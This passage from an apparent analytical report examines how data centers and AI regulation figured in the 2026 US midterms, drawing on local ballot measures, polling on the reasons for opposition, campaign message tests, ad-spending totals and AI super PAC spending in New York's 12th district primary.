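H is the Democratic margin in places with a data center dispute, and C is the margin in comparison places. The result is the issue's effect only if both groups would otherwise have moved by the same amount. Researchers can check this by running the same calculation for 2018 to 2022, before most of the disputes began. If the places with disputes were already moving toward Democrats faster, data centers can't be the whole explanation. The best comparison places may be those where developers announced projects shortly after the election, because they would have appealed to the industry for the same reasons,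 but their residents would have voted without knowing about the plans.

A panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once, could identify voters who changed sides. Before the campaign, researchers would record people's party, their view of data centers and their intended vote. After the election, they would ask how those people had voted. If data centers changed votes, Republicans who opposed them at the start should have defected more often than equally loyal Republicans who didn't. The difference should be larger in races where the candidates disagreed about data centers, like South Carolina's, than in races where both opposed them. If 8% of the opponents and 5% of the other Republicans defected, the survey would need more than 2,000 Republican respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The University of Massachusetts researchers' August survey on data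 centers had 1,000 respondents from all parties combined.

Researchers could use voter files to test whether Republicans stayed home. These state lists of registered voters include their addresses and the elections they voted in, but not the candidates they chose. Researchers could compare turnout among Republicans living near a proposed data center with turnout among similar Republicans farther away, both in 2026 and in earlier midterms. South Carolina doesn't register voters by party, so a study there would have to identify likely Republicans by the primaries they had voted in. States need weeks or months to add a new election to their files, and no voter-file or panel study of data centers and the midterms appears to have come out by early December 2026.

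## Local votes on data centers and what they say about concern over AI

On the day of the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counted the results for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Voters opposed development in 40 of them, approving 27 measures and rejecting 13.

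| Type of measure | Number | Where | Voters' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Rezoning or other step toward construction | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Rejected |
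| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Review requirement for certain developments | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

The last row is Harwood, North Dakota, the only place where the side favoring development won. Some early reports gave different totals. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) said that communities had passed close to 40 restrictions, but 13 of the 40 wins came from voters rejecting proposals. A Semafor story quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) said the votes took place in nine states. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) listed five outright bans in Ohio, two more than Ballotpedia, perhaps because Ballotpedia counts a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

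### What voters decided

In Edgewater, Florida, voters wrote a data center ban into the city charter. Semafor reported that they did so "overwhelmingly."

Grove City, Ohio, took a less direct approach with Issue 28, which now requires developers to get voters' approval for any project, data center or not, that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power, or half a million gallons of water a day. In Perry, Ohio, Issue 16 requires developers of the largest data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. A resident who likes AI but worries that the town will be left with the costs could easily vote for Issue 16.

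The measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, applied to a single site, where a developer had proposed a data center that would cost $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia News. Residents must now approve any project there that costs more than $450 million. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four separate requests to rezone residential land for industry.

None of these measures regulates what AI systems may do. The purpose of the ban that Monterey Park, California, approved in June, for example, was to "protect air quality, drinking water resources, and public health" (Spotlight PA, 2026). Local governments have little power over what AI systems do, so residents who are afraid of AI have few other ways to vote on it.

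### How much the results prove

These votes are better evidence of what people will do about data centers than any candidate race. Each measure covered one subject, the ballot listed no party beside the choices, and voters could oppose a data center without giving up a preferred candidate. In 32 of the 41 contests, the result was also binding, so voting against a data center meant turning down real jobs and tax revenue.

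A habit of voting yes, or of voting no when unsure, can't explain the results either. Opposing development meant voting yes on 28 measures and no on the other 13, and opponents lost only once.

The number of wins makes voters look more united than they may have been. Suppose opponents averaged 65% of the vote, and towns varied around this average with a standard deviation of 8 points. Opponents would then win about 97% of the contests, or 40 out of 41, even though about a third of voters sided with the developers.

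The towns that voted also weren't a random sample. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that residents had petitioned to put 31 of the 38 measures Ballotpedia had found by September on the ballot. A town that welcomes its data center has no reason to start a petition, and some towns that object may be unable to. In *Data center expansion and the AI backlash* (Grossmann, 2026), the sociologist Vasundhara Kaul says that counties with larger non-white populations tend to have more data centers, even after accounting for population, available land and state tax policy. She and her co-author Daniel Schiff argue that powerful groups tend to push harms onto people who are less able to object.

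A statewide vote would have avoided most of this selection. Organizers in Ohio sought one on a constitutional amendment banning data centers above 25 megawatts, but they did not collect the required 413,487 signatures by July. Still, the towns that voted probably did not differ much from the rest of Ohio. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction, though a temporary ban is easier to support than a permanent one.

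Turnout probably helped opponents a little, because Democrats oppose data centers more often than Republicans do and had a very good election year. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that many Americans were unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. These people may also have skipped the local question on their ballots, leaving the decision to voters with stronger views.

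### Whether Republican and Democratic areas voted alike

At the post-election webinar that Mills reported on, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that in areas that restricted data centers, "you don't see much of a difference between Democrats and Republicans." The results roughly fit this. Opponents of development won 27 of the 28 contests in the six states that Trump carried in 2024, and all 13 in the four that Harris carried. But this comparison is by state, so a Democratic town in Ohio counts as Trump territory. Opponents also won nearly everywhere, which makes a party difference hard to detect from a list of winners.

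Polls do show a difference between the parties. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that in April about three-quarters of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed construction in their local area. If people voted as they answered the poll, restrictions would pass in both Democratic and Republican towns, but by wider margins in Democratic ones. Testing Persily's claim properly would require comparing precinct results for each measure with those for president.

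### The reasons opponents give

When pollsters let people explain their opposition to data centers in their own words, most talk about resources and their surroundings. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans opposed a local AI data center, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear plant. The following month, Gallup asked opponents why. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, including utility bills. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself.

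Many more people report a concern when a survey question names it. In a December 2025 Change Research poll, 65% of respondents said they were very concerned about how data centers' electricity use would affect energy prices. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) describes a July AP-NORC survey in which majorities were extremely or very concerned about electricity prices and water supplies near data centers. About six in ten wanted to limit the number of new data centers. In August, Desjardins and Anderson reported for PBS that critics also complained about noise and falling property values.

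Electricity prices may matter less than these figures suggest. In November 2025, Stephen Ansolabehere of Harvard asked 1,000 Americans what a large facility would do to their area and whether they would support it. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that expected effects on quality of life were twice as important as electricity prices in explaining support. According to Harvard's Salata Institute, Ansolabehere concluded that people judge data centers as they do other big industrial projects. But about 40% of his respondents supported a local data center and 32% opposed one, so they were much more favorable to data centers than the public that voted a year later.

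Focus groups have turned up vaguer complaints that a poll with a fixed list of answers would probably miss. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard participants call data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works." Some wondered whether the centers would help companies collect more personal information. When moderators explained that data centers run GPS navigation and Netflix, some participants replied that those already worked fine.

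### Whether concern about AI drives the opposition

Several researchers think local complaints about data centers reflect broader attitudes toward AI and large technology companies. The consulting firm Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters and found that these attitudes predicted opposition better than living near a data center did, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026). Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) notes that Pew also found little effect of living nearby. In WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026), the political scientist Matt Levendusky concludes that the opposition isn't "not in my backyard" sentiment, because people near and far oppose data centers equally.

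That conclusion doesn't follow, because Milltown compared attitudes toward AI with distance, which is a poor measure of how much someone worries about local harm. These surveys ask people how they would feel about a data center near them, so even someone who lives 200 miles from the nearest one has to imagine the noise and the bill. People who have never lived near a landfill don't want one either. The relationship could also run the other way, if a fight over a local project turns people against AI companies. Milltown advises AI labs, and its respondents were unusually mild, with 38% saying they would support a data center near their home and 34% saying they would oppose it (Axios, 2026).

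*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes an experiment by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute. Researchers randomly assigned 809 adults to consider one facility within 10 miles of home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. People liked the warehouse most, followed by the nuclear plant, the data center and the landfill. They expected data centers to bring the fewest benefits to their town and rated data center developers as the most willing to break promises. A third of those assigned the warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, always favorably. Of those assigned the data center, 15% mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those mentions were skeptical.

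UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people considering a data center "are passing judgment on the AI industry at large." The experiment doesn't establish this, because a data center differs from a warehouse in jobs, water and electricity as well as in its connection to AI, and any of these could explain why people like it less. The results also show that expected benefits to the town mattered a lot to whether people would accept a facility. Distrust of big technology companies looks like a weak explanation, since warehouses make people think of Amazon and were still the most popular choice.

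The writer Andy Masley makes the same point about warehouses, and TechSpot quotes his conclusion that people are reacting to "object-level local environmental and economic harms." *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues instead that physical harm can't be the real objection, because support for data centers has fallen below support for coal plants, which cause many deaths nearby. But people act on the harms they believe in, and they may believe that a coal plant at least provides local jobs.

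A more direct test is to mention AI to some people and not to others. Change Research told some voters that data centers power technologies such as AI and told others that they store information and process data. Nationally, opposition was 55% when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't, a gap barely larger than chance alone might produce in a survey of 2,702 people. The wording made almost no difference when the question was about construction in the respondent's own area. By April 2026, however, many voters probably thought of AI whenever they heard "data center," even when the question didn't mention AI. In a Heatmap poll that Masley discusses, people objected more to an "AI data center" than to a traditional one, though they liked even the traditional one much less than other kinds of buildings.

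*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) provides the best evidence that opposition to data centers is distinct from fear of AI. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between the early spring and the summer of 2026. Meanwhile, the share of people expecting AI to harm the country barely changed, going from 42% to 39%, and demand for regulation didn't change either. Growing fear of AI therefore can't explain the growing opposition. Levendusky suggests that press coverage and rising electricity bills might. Existing fear of AI may still have made people more willing to believe what they heard about data centers.

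Annenberg also compared people by how much they use AI. Among those who never used it, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. But the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64% and 60%. This rules out only a very strong link between expecting harm from AI and opposing a data center. If people who expected harm were 30 points more likely than others to oppose one, the 25-point difference in expectations would produce a gap in opposition of only 7.5 points. With groups this small, the 4-point gap Annenberg found is compatible with that.

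Some people support AI development but don't want a data center near their home. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% of them would support a data center within 10 miles of their home.

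Other opponents' motives are hard to separate. Sharmin Hossain, who protested outside a senator's office in Philadelphia in August, told WHYY that she and her friends were scared of AI. She also listed climate change, water, electricity costs and surveillance, and she doesn't live near a proposed site. In NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says the opposition reflects fears that AI will take people's jobs or eliminate humanity. None of these surveys measured how many opponents fear that AI will eliminate humanity, which is the fear closest to what AI safety groups campaign on. A ban in Edgewater would do little to address that fear, because the developer can build the same data center in another town.

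A survey could test whether opposition to data centers comes from their local effects or from concern about AI by describing the same building in four ways. Half the respondents would read that it trains advanced AI models and half that it stores hospital records. Within each half, a random half would also read that the developer had guaranteed low noise and no increase in local electricity bills. If opposition came mostly from local effects, the guarantee would remove much of it whatever the building was for. If it came mostly from concern about AI, the hospital version would be far more popular even without the guarantee. The pollster could also ask everyone beforehand how much they worried about losing jobs to AI and about losing control of it, then check which of these worries was associated with a stronger reaction to the AI version.

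## Which campaign messages about AI were tested and used

Opposition to data centers gave candidates an obvious subject for their ads in 2026, but a position can be popular without winning votes. Before buying airtime, campaigns can check whether a message wins support by running a message test, a randomized experiment that compares candidate support between people who were shown the message and people who were not.

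### How a message test works

The pollster recruits a large group of people, usually online, and records their party and how they voted last time. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a treatment group, which watches the ad, or a control group, which watches something unrelated or nothing at all. Afterwards everyone answers the same question about which candidate they would vote for. The estimated effect is the difference between the groups:

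Effect = share of treatment group supporting the candidate − share of control group supporting the candidate

If 51.2% of the people who saw the ad support the candidate, compared with 50% of those who didn't, the effect is 1.2 percentage points. Because assignment to see the ad was random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. Respondents don't have to judge whether the ad changed their minds, as they do with "more or less likely" questions, so approval from loyal supporters can't inflate the estimate.

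Detecting effects of this size requires very large samples. With 1,000 people in each group, chance can easily produce a gap of 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 1.2 points, a pollster would need about 27,000 people per group, or about 7,000 if party and past vote explained three-quarters of the variation in people's choices. Researchers therefore learn little from a single small test of an AI message and get better estimates by pooling many tests.

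### Why effects shrink outside the survey

In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analyzed 617 ads that 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. They had the complete archive of the testing firm Swayable, so campaigns could not leave out ads that failed. The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

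Some ads worked better than others. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the standard deviation of the true effects was 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points in the three sets of races, or roughly half the average effect. Hewitt and colleagues found that common theories about persuasion, such as the value of attacks, emotion or new facts, explained very little of this variation. Features that predicted a strong ad in 2018 did not do so in 2020. An AI message that tested well in one year may likewise do no better than average in the next.

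Coppock, Hill and Vavreck estimated an even smaller effect in a 2020 article on 49 ads about the candidates in the 2016 presidential race. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* puts the average effect on vote choice at 0.7 points with a standard error of 0.7, too small to distinguish from zero. Inattention can't explain this, because more than nine in ten people in the treatment groups reported having seen a campaign ad.

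Outside a survey, many people look at their phones while an ad plays. They also see the other side's ads, and they vote days or weeks later. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran digital ads that appeared more than 1.1 million times, compared precinct results, and found a small effect on Democratic vote share. They note that such effects also fade quickly. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that in general elections between a Democrat and a Republican, campaign contact almost never persuaded meaningful numbers of voters.

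For the 2020 races below the presidency, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that effects were about 100 times as large in surveys (1.51 points) as in the field (0.015 points). This ratio is only a rough conversion, and the total effect can be larger than it implies because small effects can add up over a large amount of advertising. But a 2-point result for an AI message in a survey does not mean the message will add 2 points on election day.

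### Blue Rose's tests of AI messages

Between January 2025 and March 2026, Blue Rose Research ran experiments on more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos. In the pooled results, videos with what the firm calls "AI-specific populism" raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

Its example is a script for an "American Stability Plan." The script warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and that large corporations want to fire everyone and keep the profits. It promises that anyone who loses a job to AI will get a new one, with income protected up to $250,000. It also promises that families will get health care without premiums and that people willing to work will keep their homes. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for the plan. The script ends by accusing unnamed opponents of working "for the bots."

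Blue Rose did not publish the size of the effect, the number of AI videos, any margins of error or a separate result for the example script. If only a dozen videos were about AI, one or two unusually good ones could account for the topic's lead.

Even a large effect could come from the script's promises of a job, free health care or a tax on billionaires rather than from fear of AI. A test could separate the two explanations by keeping the promises but blaming the job losses on a recession. The script proposes no rules for AI systems or the companies that build them. Viewers in a survey also don't hear an opponent dispute the 75% figure or ask what the plan would cost.

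Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) reports the effects of a set of shorter messages written for candidates for governor and gives each message a percentile rank.

| Message | Effect on support, in points | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| People, not machines, should make high-stakes decisions | +1.9 | 95th |
| Protect people from AI scams and deepfakes | +1.7 | 92nd |
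| Require consent and pay for artists whose work AI copies | +1.3 | 69th |
| Put children's safety first | +1.3 | 68th |
| Stand up to Trump and tech billionaires over data centers | +0.6 | 30th |
| Oppose data centers that shift costs onto communities | +0.6 | 28th |
| Use AI to prepare for extreme weather | +0.4 | 20th |

The attack on billionaires did poorly here, so populist language alone can't explain the success of the AI videos. The script's promises may have mattered more, or populism may work better in video than in text. There are no margins of error, so the order of neighboring messages means little, but the top two lead the data center messages by more than a point.

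Both data center messages mentioned energy costs, and both ranked near the bottom, even though higher utility costs were voters' greatest worry about data centers. In a separate exercise, Blue Rose Research ranked 11 such worries by repeated comparison, and higher utility costs won 64% of their match-ups, the highest share. Voters who already blame data centers for high bills learn nothing new from an ad that does the same, and may doubt that a new governor would lower their bills. The research was done before opposition to data centers rose sharply over the summer, so the same messages might have done better in October.

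None of the seven messages mentions a catastrophe or the loss of human control over AI. The top message comes closest, but it is about decisions on health care, job applications and legal rights.

### Statements with the names removed

In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested language more simply. In the same survey as their experiment on candidates' positions, they showed voters unattributed statements by five public figures, in random order, and asked whether they agreed.

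| Speaker | Statement, in brief | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks, investor and White House adviser | The country must cut red tape and help its AI companies win | 35% |
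| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

The most popular statement called for moral discernment from AI developers, which few people would oppose. Hawley's result is more informative because his statement is a sweeping condemnation, yet more voters agreed with it than with any of the three optimistic statements. Two of the optimistic statements still drew little disagreement, 18% for Altman's and 21% for Sacks's. Voters split almost evenly on Andreessen's, with 31% disagreeing.

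Removing the names kept people from judging the statements by who said them. In a campaign, voters know who is speaking, and Hawley's name would probably attract some Republicans and repel some Democrats. The statements also differ in subject, tone and length, so the test can't show which of these made one more popular. It measured agreement, with no candidate to support and no control group, so it can't show whether any of the five would win votes.

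### How much campaigns spent

Published totals for the ads that campaigns ran in 2026 differ enormously. MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026) reported on September 3 that AdImpact, the ad-tracking firm that published the *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026), had counted $7.6 million in spending on data center ads. The figure covers only broadcast ads, and it may leave out ads that mention data centers in passing, because AdImpact's staff give each ad at most three issue labels.

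*Voters are fed up with data centers* (MPR News, 2026) reports an NPR analysis of AdImpact data that found more than $45 million in spending from January to August on ads that mentioned data centers. The analysis covered races for governor, House and Senate, including primaries. Georgia's race for governor alone accounted for $12.8 million, more than the $7.6 million in AdImpact's entire national count, so the two definitions must cover very different sets of ads.

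*Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports the largest figure, also based on AdImpact's data. The $173 million covers the general election up to the last days of October, when campaigns advertise most heavily. If Otterbein and Thompson counted ads the same way NPR did, campaigns and outside groups spent at least $128 million of it after August.

Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, searched for ads on a broader subject, "tech accountability," which includes online safety for children, surveillance and Big Tech as well as data centers. Its *The AI Election* (2026) found such ads in 136 federal and governors' races and put spending at $60 million "by some estimates." The broader subject should produce a larger total than data centers alone, but the group had no access to AdImpact's data and could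 not search ads on streaming television, so its figure is best read as a minimum.

| Source | Total | Ads counted | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdImpact | $7.6 million | Broadcast ads with data centers as one of up to three issues | To about September 3 |
| MPR News | More than $45 million | Ads mentioning data centers, including in primaries | January to August |
| Tech Oversight | About $60 million | Ads on technology companies, online safety or data centers | July 1 to October 30 |
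| Otterbein and Thompson | $173 million | Ads about data centers in the general election | To October 31 |

None of these totals measures spending on AI alone. An ad that attacks someone over taxes, health care and data centers can count in full, even if the part about data centers lasts five seconds. In AdImpact's count, data centers ranked only 43rd of 78 issues by early September.

### What the ads were about

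Nearly all the data center ads were negative. Greenwood (2026), in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*, reports that the Absecon Group, a political strategy firm, counted digital ads on the subject. Of 685 campaigns that took a clear position, 636 criticized data centers or called for more regulation of them, and 10 defended them. AdImpact told Otterbein and Thompson that it could not identify an overtly positive ad, although its own snapshot had described one from a group in Texas. Supporters of the industry made their case elsewhere, and Ecarma (2026), in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, quotes a social media post from the nonprofit Build American AI saying that data centers "are not evil" and provide jobs.

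According to Tech Oversight, the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. Republicans and Democrats used similar language about costs. An ad for David Crowley, the Democratic nominee for governor of Wisconsin, promised to stop AI data centers from making energy bills "skyrocket," and one for Florida's Republican nominee, Byron Donalds, attacked data centers that "jack up utility rates." The ads about corruption presented data centers as evidence that a politician worked for someone other than voters. Six ads in Georgia made this accusation against Burt Jones, a Republican who lost his party's runoff for governor.

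Land and water were a third theme. Crowley's opponent, Tom Tiffany, ran an ad with the line "Our lakes run dry, family farms paved over." Tech Oversight also found candidates' ads about AI's dangers, protecting children, and insurers using AI to deny health coverage, but did not count these separately.

Nobody has published a count of ads that mention catastrophe or loss of control. AdImpact, MPR News, Tech Oversight, Greenwood and two other news outlets describe about 20 ads between them, and none of the descriptions includes either subject. Even in a random sample of 20, that result would be consistent with a true share as high as 14%. These ads weren't chosen at random, but reporters' selection makes a high share less likely, because an ad about AI escaping human control would have stood out among dozens about electricity bills. A reasonable guess is that fewer than one in 20 ads about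 AI or data centers mentioned such a risk. Tech Oversight's listed search terms don't include "artificial intelligence," so its search could have missed some relevant ads.

Candidates' websites also emphasized data centers, which made up the largest share of their AI policies in a Washington Post analysis cited by PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. The analysis found that candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI on their sites.

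Campaigns therefore put most of their money into data centers, which Blue Rose's March test had ranked low, and little into the two subjects it had ranked highest. One reason may be that data centers made it easier to attack an opponent, who may well have voted for a data center's tax break but is hard to blame for deepfakes. Egan reports in *Data Centers Are Suddenly Everywhere in Democratic Campaigns* that Democratic strategists had been looking for a villain besides Trump and had already tried Elon Musk and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The Democratic pollster Zac McCrary told her that voters already wanted a fight over utility bills and that data centers gave them a target.

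### A Republican script

Tony Fabrizio, Trump's longtime pollster, sent Republican candidates a two-page memo in September on how to answer attacks over data centers. *Trump pollster gives GOP a data center survival guide* (Isenstadt, 2026) reports that the memo called unqualified support for more data centers "a losing position." Fabrizio told candidates never to say "I support building more data centers," because the line would end up in an opponent's ad. He also warned them not to open with jobs or competition with China.

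In Fabrizio's script, the candidate first agrees that voters are right to worry about bills, the power grid and water, then refuses to support any project that families would have to subsidize. Finally, the candidate says a project may go ahead if the company supplies its own power, protects customers from higher rates and safeguards local water. Fabrizio wanted candidates to present these conditions as enforceable so that voters would see the candidates as imposing rules on technology companies.

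In Fabrizio's polling, 61% of registered voters would allow data centers to be built with conditions and 28% would prohibit them. Those figures measure support for a policy, not the effect of the script. A middle option also tends to attract people without firm views, and the conditions removed the main objections to building. Candidates who followed the advice also had to contend with Trump, who called the complaints about data centers "all a hoax" on the day Fabrizio sent the memo.

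### Whether the data center message worked

According to Reason, operatives from both parties told the New York Post just before the election that messages against data centers were performing poorly with voters. After the election, Dave Vorland compared ad data with results in a post on X and found that Democrats who featured data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't.

The operatives' judgment fits Blue Rose's results, but both of the firm's data center messages still raised support by 0.6 points. They were weak only compared with other messages a campaign could have run with the same money.

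Britschgi replied that both parties had moved the same way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Democrats and Republicans were both running data center ads in the races for governor of Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Florida, and that Michigan's Republican Senate nominee, Mike Rogers, backed a one-year moratorium. According to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026), Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had courted the industry, wanted to restrict data centers in rural areas and take away their tax incentives. Raw Story's *Trump operatives caught torching his ‘Golden Goose’ in misleading attack mailer* (2026) describes a mailer from an offshoot of Trump's super PAC that attacked a North Carolina Democrat over data centers.

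Spending was less balanced than these examples suggest. Otterbein and Thompson reported that Democrats spent $140 million in the general election and Republicans spent $28 million. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million on the subject and Republicans spent nothing. NPR found that spending for each party's candidates was nearly equal through August, but more than half of the Republican money had gone to Georgia, much of it to ads in the Republican primary. Republicans could still have weakened the attacks by changing their positions. Senator Jon Husted, the main target in Ohio, ran no ads about data centers but introduced a bill to protect customers from higher rates.

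The other reply is that campaigns advertise most where they expect a close race. More than half of the $173 million went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Tech Oversight found its broader category of ads in 86% of toss-up Senate races and in every toss-up race for governor. The issue was also most likely to come up in these places, since E&E News' *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way* (2026) found data centers planned or under construction in 40 of 69 competitive House districts.

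A hypothetical set of 100 races shows how this could make useful ads look harmful. Suppose Democrats gain 8 points in competitive races, where Republicans also campaign hard, and 12 points elsewhere. Data center ads add 1 point wherever they run, but most of them run in the competitive races.

| Races | With data center ads | Without data center ads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 competitive | 40 races, gain of 9 points | 10 races, gain of 8 points |
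| 50 others | 10 races, gain of 13 points | 40 races, gain of 12 points |
| Average gain | 9.8 points | 11.2 points |

Democrats with the ads do 1.4 points worse on average, even though the ads helped every one of them. Some real winners would distort a comparison this way. *The Democrats Who Weren't Supposed to Win* (Sifry, 2026) describes Lakesha Womack, who took a North Carolina House district that Trump had carried by 14 points. She ran no television ads and had spent only $55,000 by mid-October. In a study of television ads, she would count as a Democrat who did very well without mentioning data centers.

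These replies weaken the evidence that the ads failed without showing that they worked. Tech Oversight argues that the ads must have worked, because campaigns test messages carefully before paying to air them and more than 130 campaigns chose this one. But campaigns also copy one another, and the ads spread quickly once a few candidates had started. NPR counted a handful of ads mentioning data centers in January, 62 in June and about 164 in August. The campaigns' own test results, if they favored the message and were released, would be much stronger evidence than the number of campaigns that used it. Hewitt and colleagues could study the 2018 and 2020 ads only because Swayable's contracts let it share clients' results with researchers.

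## Candidates who ran on AI regulation and the money spent on them

Most candidates who brought up AI in 2026 talked about data centers, but Alex Bores built his campaign for Congress around regulating the companies that develop AI. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly and a former computer engineer, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, a part of Manhattan so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to win the seat.

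Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that two rival networks of AI super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent in all the year's primaries.

### The choice in New York's 12th district

NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* called Bores's primary one of the purest tests of voter sentiment on AI. Bores campaigned on AI regulation in his ads, social media posts and interviews. He proposed taxing companies' use of AI, protecting children, and making large developers disclose how they test their models for safety.

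But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Under Meier and Campbell's conditions, an issue cannot decide a vote unless candidates take different positions on it. A voter worried about AI might have preferred Bores because he led the effort, but could choose Lasher without giving up much. Bores's loss is therefore weak evidence that voters don't care about AI regulation.

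Bores's opponents also used the AI money against him. City & State (2026) reported that in a televised debate, Lasher and Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, accused Bores of being beholden to the AI and cryptocurrency industries. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had given money to a nonprofit tied to Public First, which was supporting Bores. Bores, the candidate best known for regulating AI companies, had to deny that he worked for them. Lasher said he would handle AI better because he was "not backed by any of the big AI companies."

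Bores's own ads discussed AI, but the super PACs mostly avoided the subject, as they did in other races. Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads* reported that in early contests in New York and three other states, both networks focused on immigration, Trump and health care. An ad for Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon, quoted by News Times (2026), praised her for "standing up to big pharma" and fighting for local jobs. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the groups also hid their connection to AI behind generic names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC.

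Polls of the district don't establish how much voters cared about AI. AARP (2026), an organization for older Americans, surveyed 416 Democrats there aged 50 or over about three weeks before the primary. Asked to choose the issue that mattered most to their vote from a list that did not include AI, 49% chose threats to democracy and 9% chose prices. Lasher led Bores 32% to 21%, with another 21% undecided.

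In March, Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) found Schlossberg at 22%, Bores at 19% and Lasher at 14%. Among voters familiar with all four major candidates, Bores had 38% and Lasher had 24%. Learning about Bores may have won people over, or people who follow a House primary in March may already have been more likely to support him. Lasher eventually won, which suggests that the result among these voters did not show how everyone would vote once they knew the candidates.

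### Whether the attacks hurt Bores

Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against Bores since December and Public First about $13 million for him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Those figures roughly match Sledge's total. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts Public First's spending at about $15 million, which may include spending by allied groups. By any of these counts, the AI networks together spent more supporting Bores than opposing him.

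A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher, and Governor Kathy Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, both endorsed him. Outside spending on the race totaled more than $40 million. With that many large advertisers, the result cannot show what effect Leading the Future's $8 million had.

Some of Bores's allies think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which advocates AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and came "within a few thousand votes" of winning. The timing gives this some support, since Leading the Future started about two months before Public First, and Bores had reached 19% by March. Public Policy Polling (2026) found in late February that 55% of likely primary voters had heard a lot or some about him lately. But Bores was also campaigning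 during those months, and candidates in open races often become better known without being attacked.

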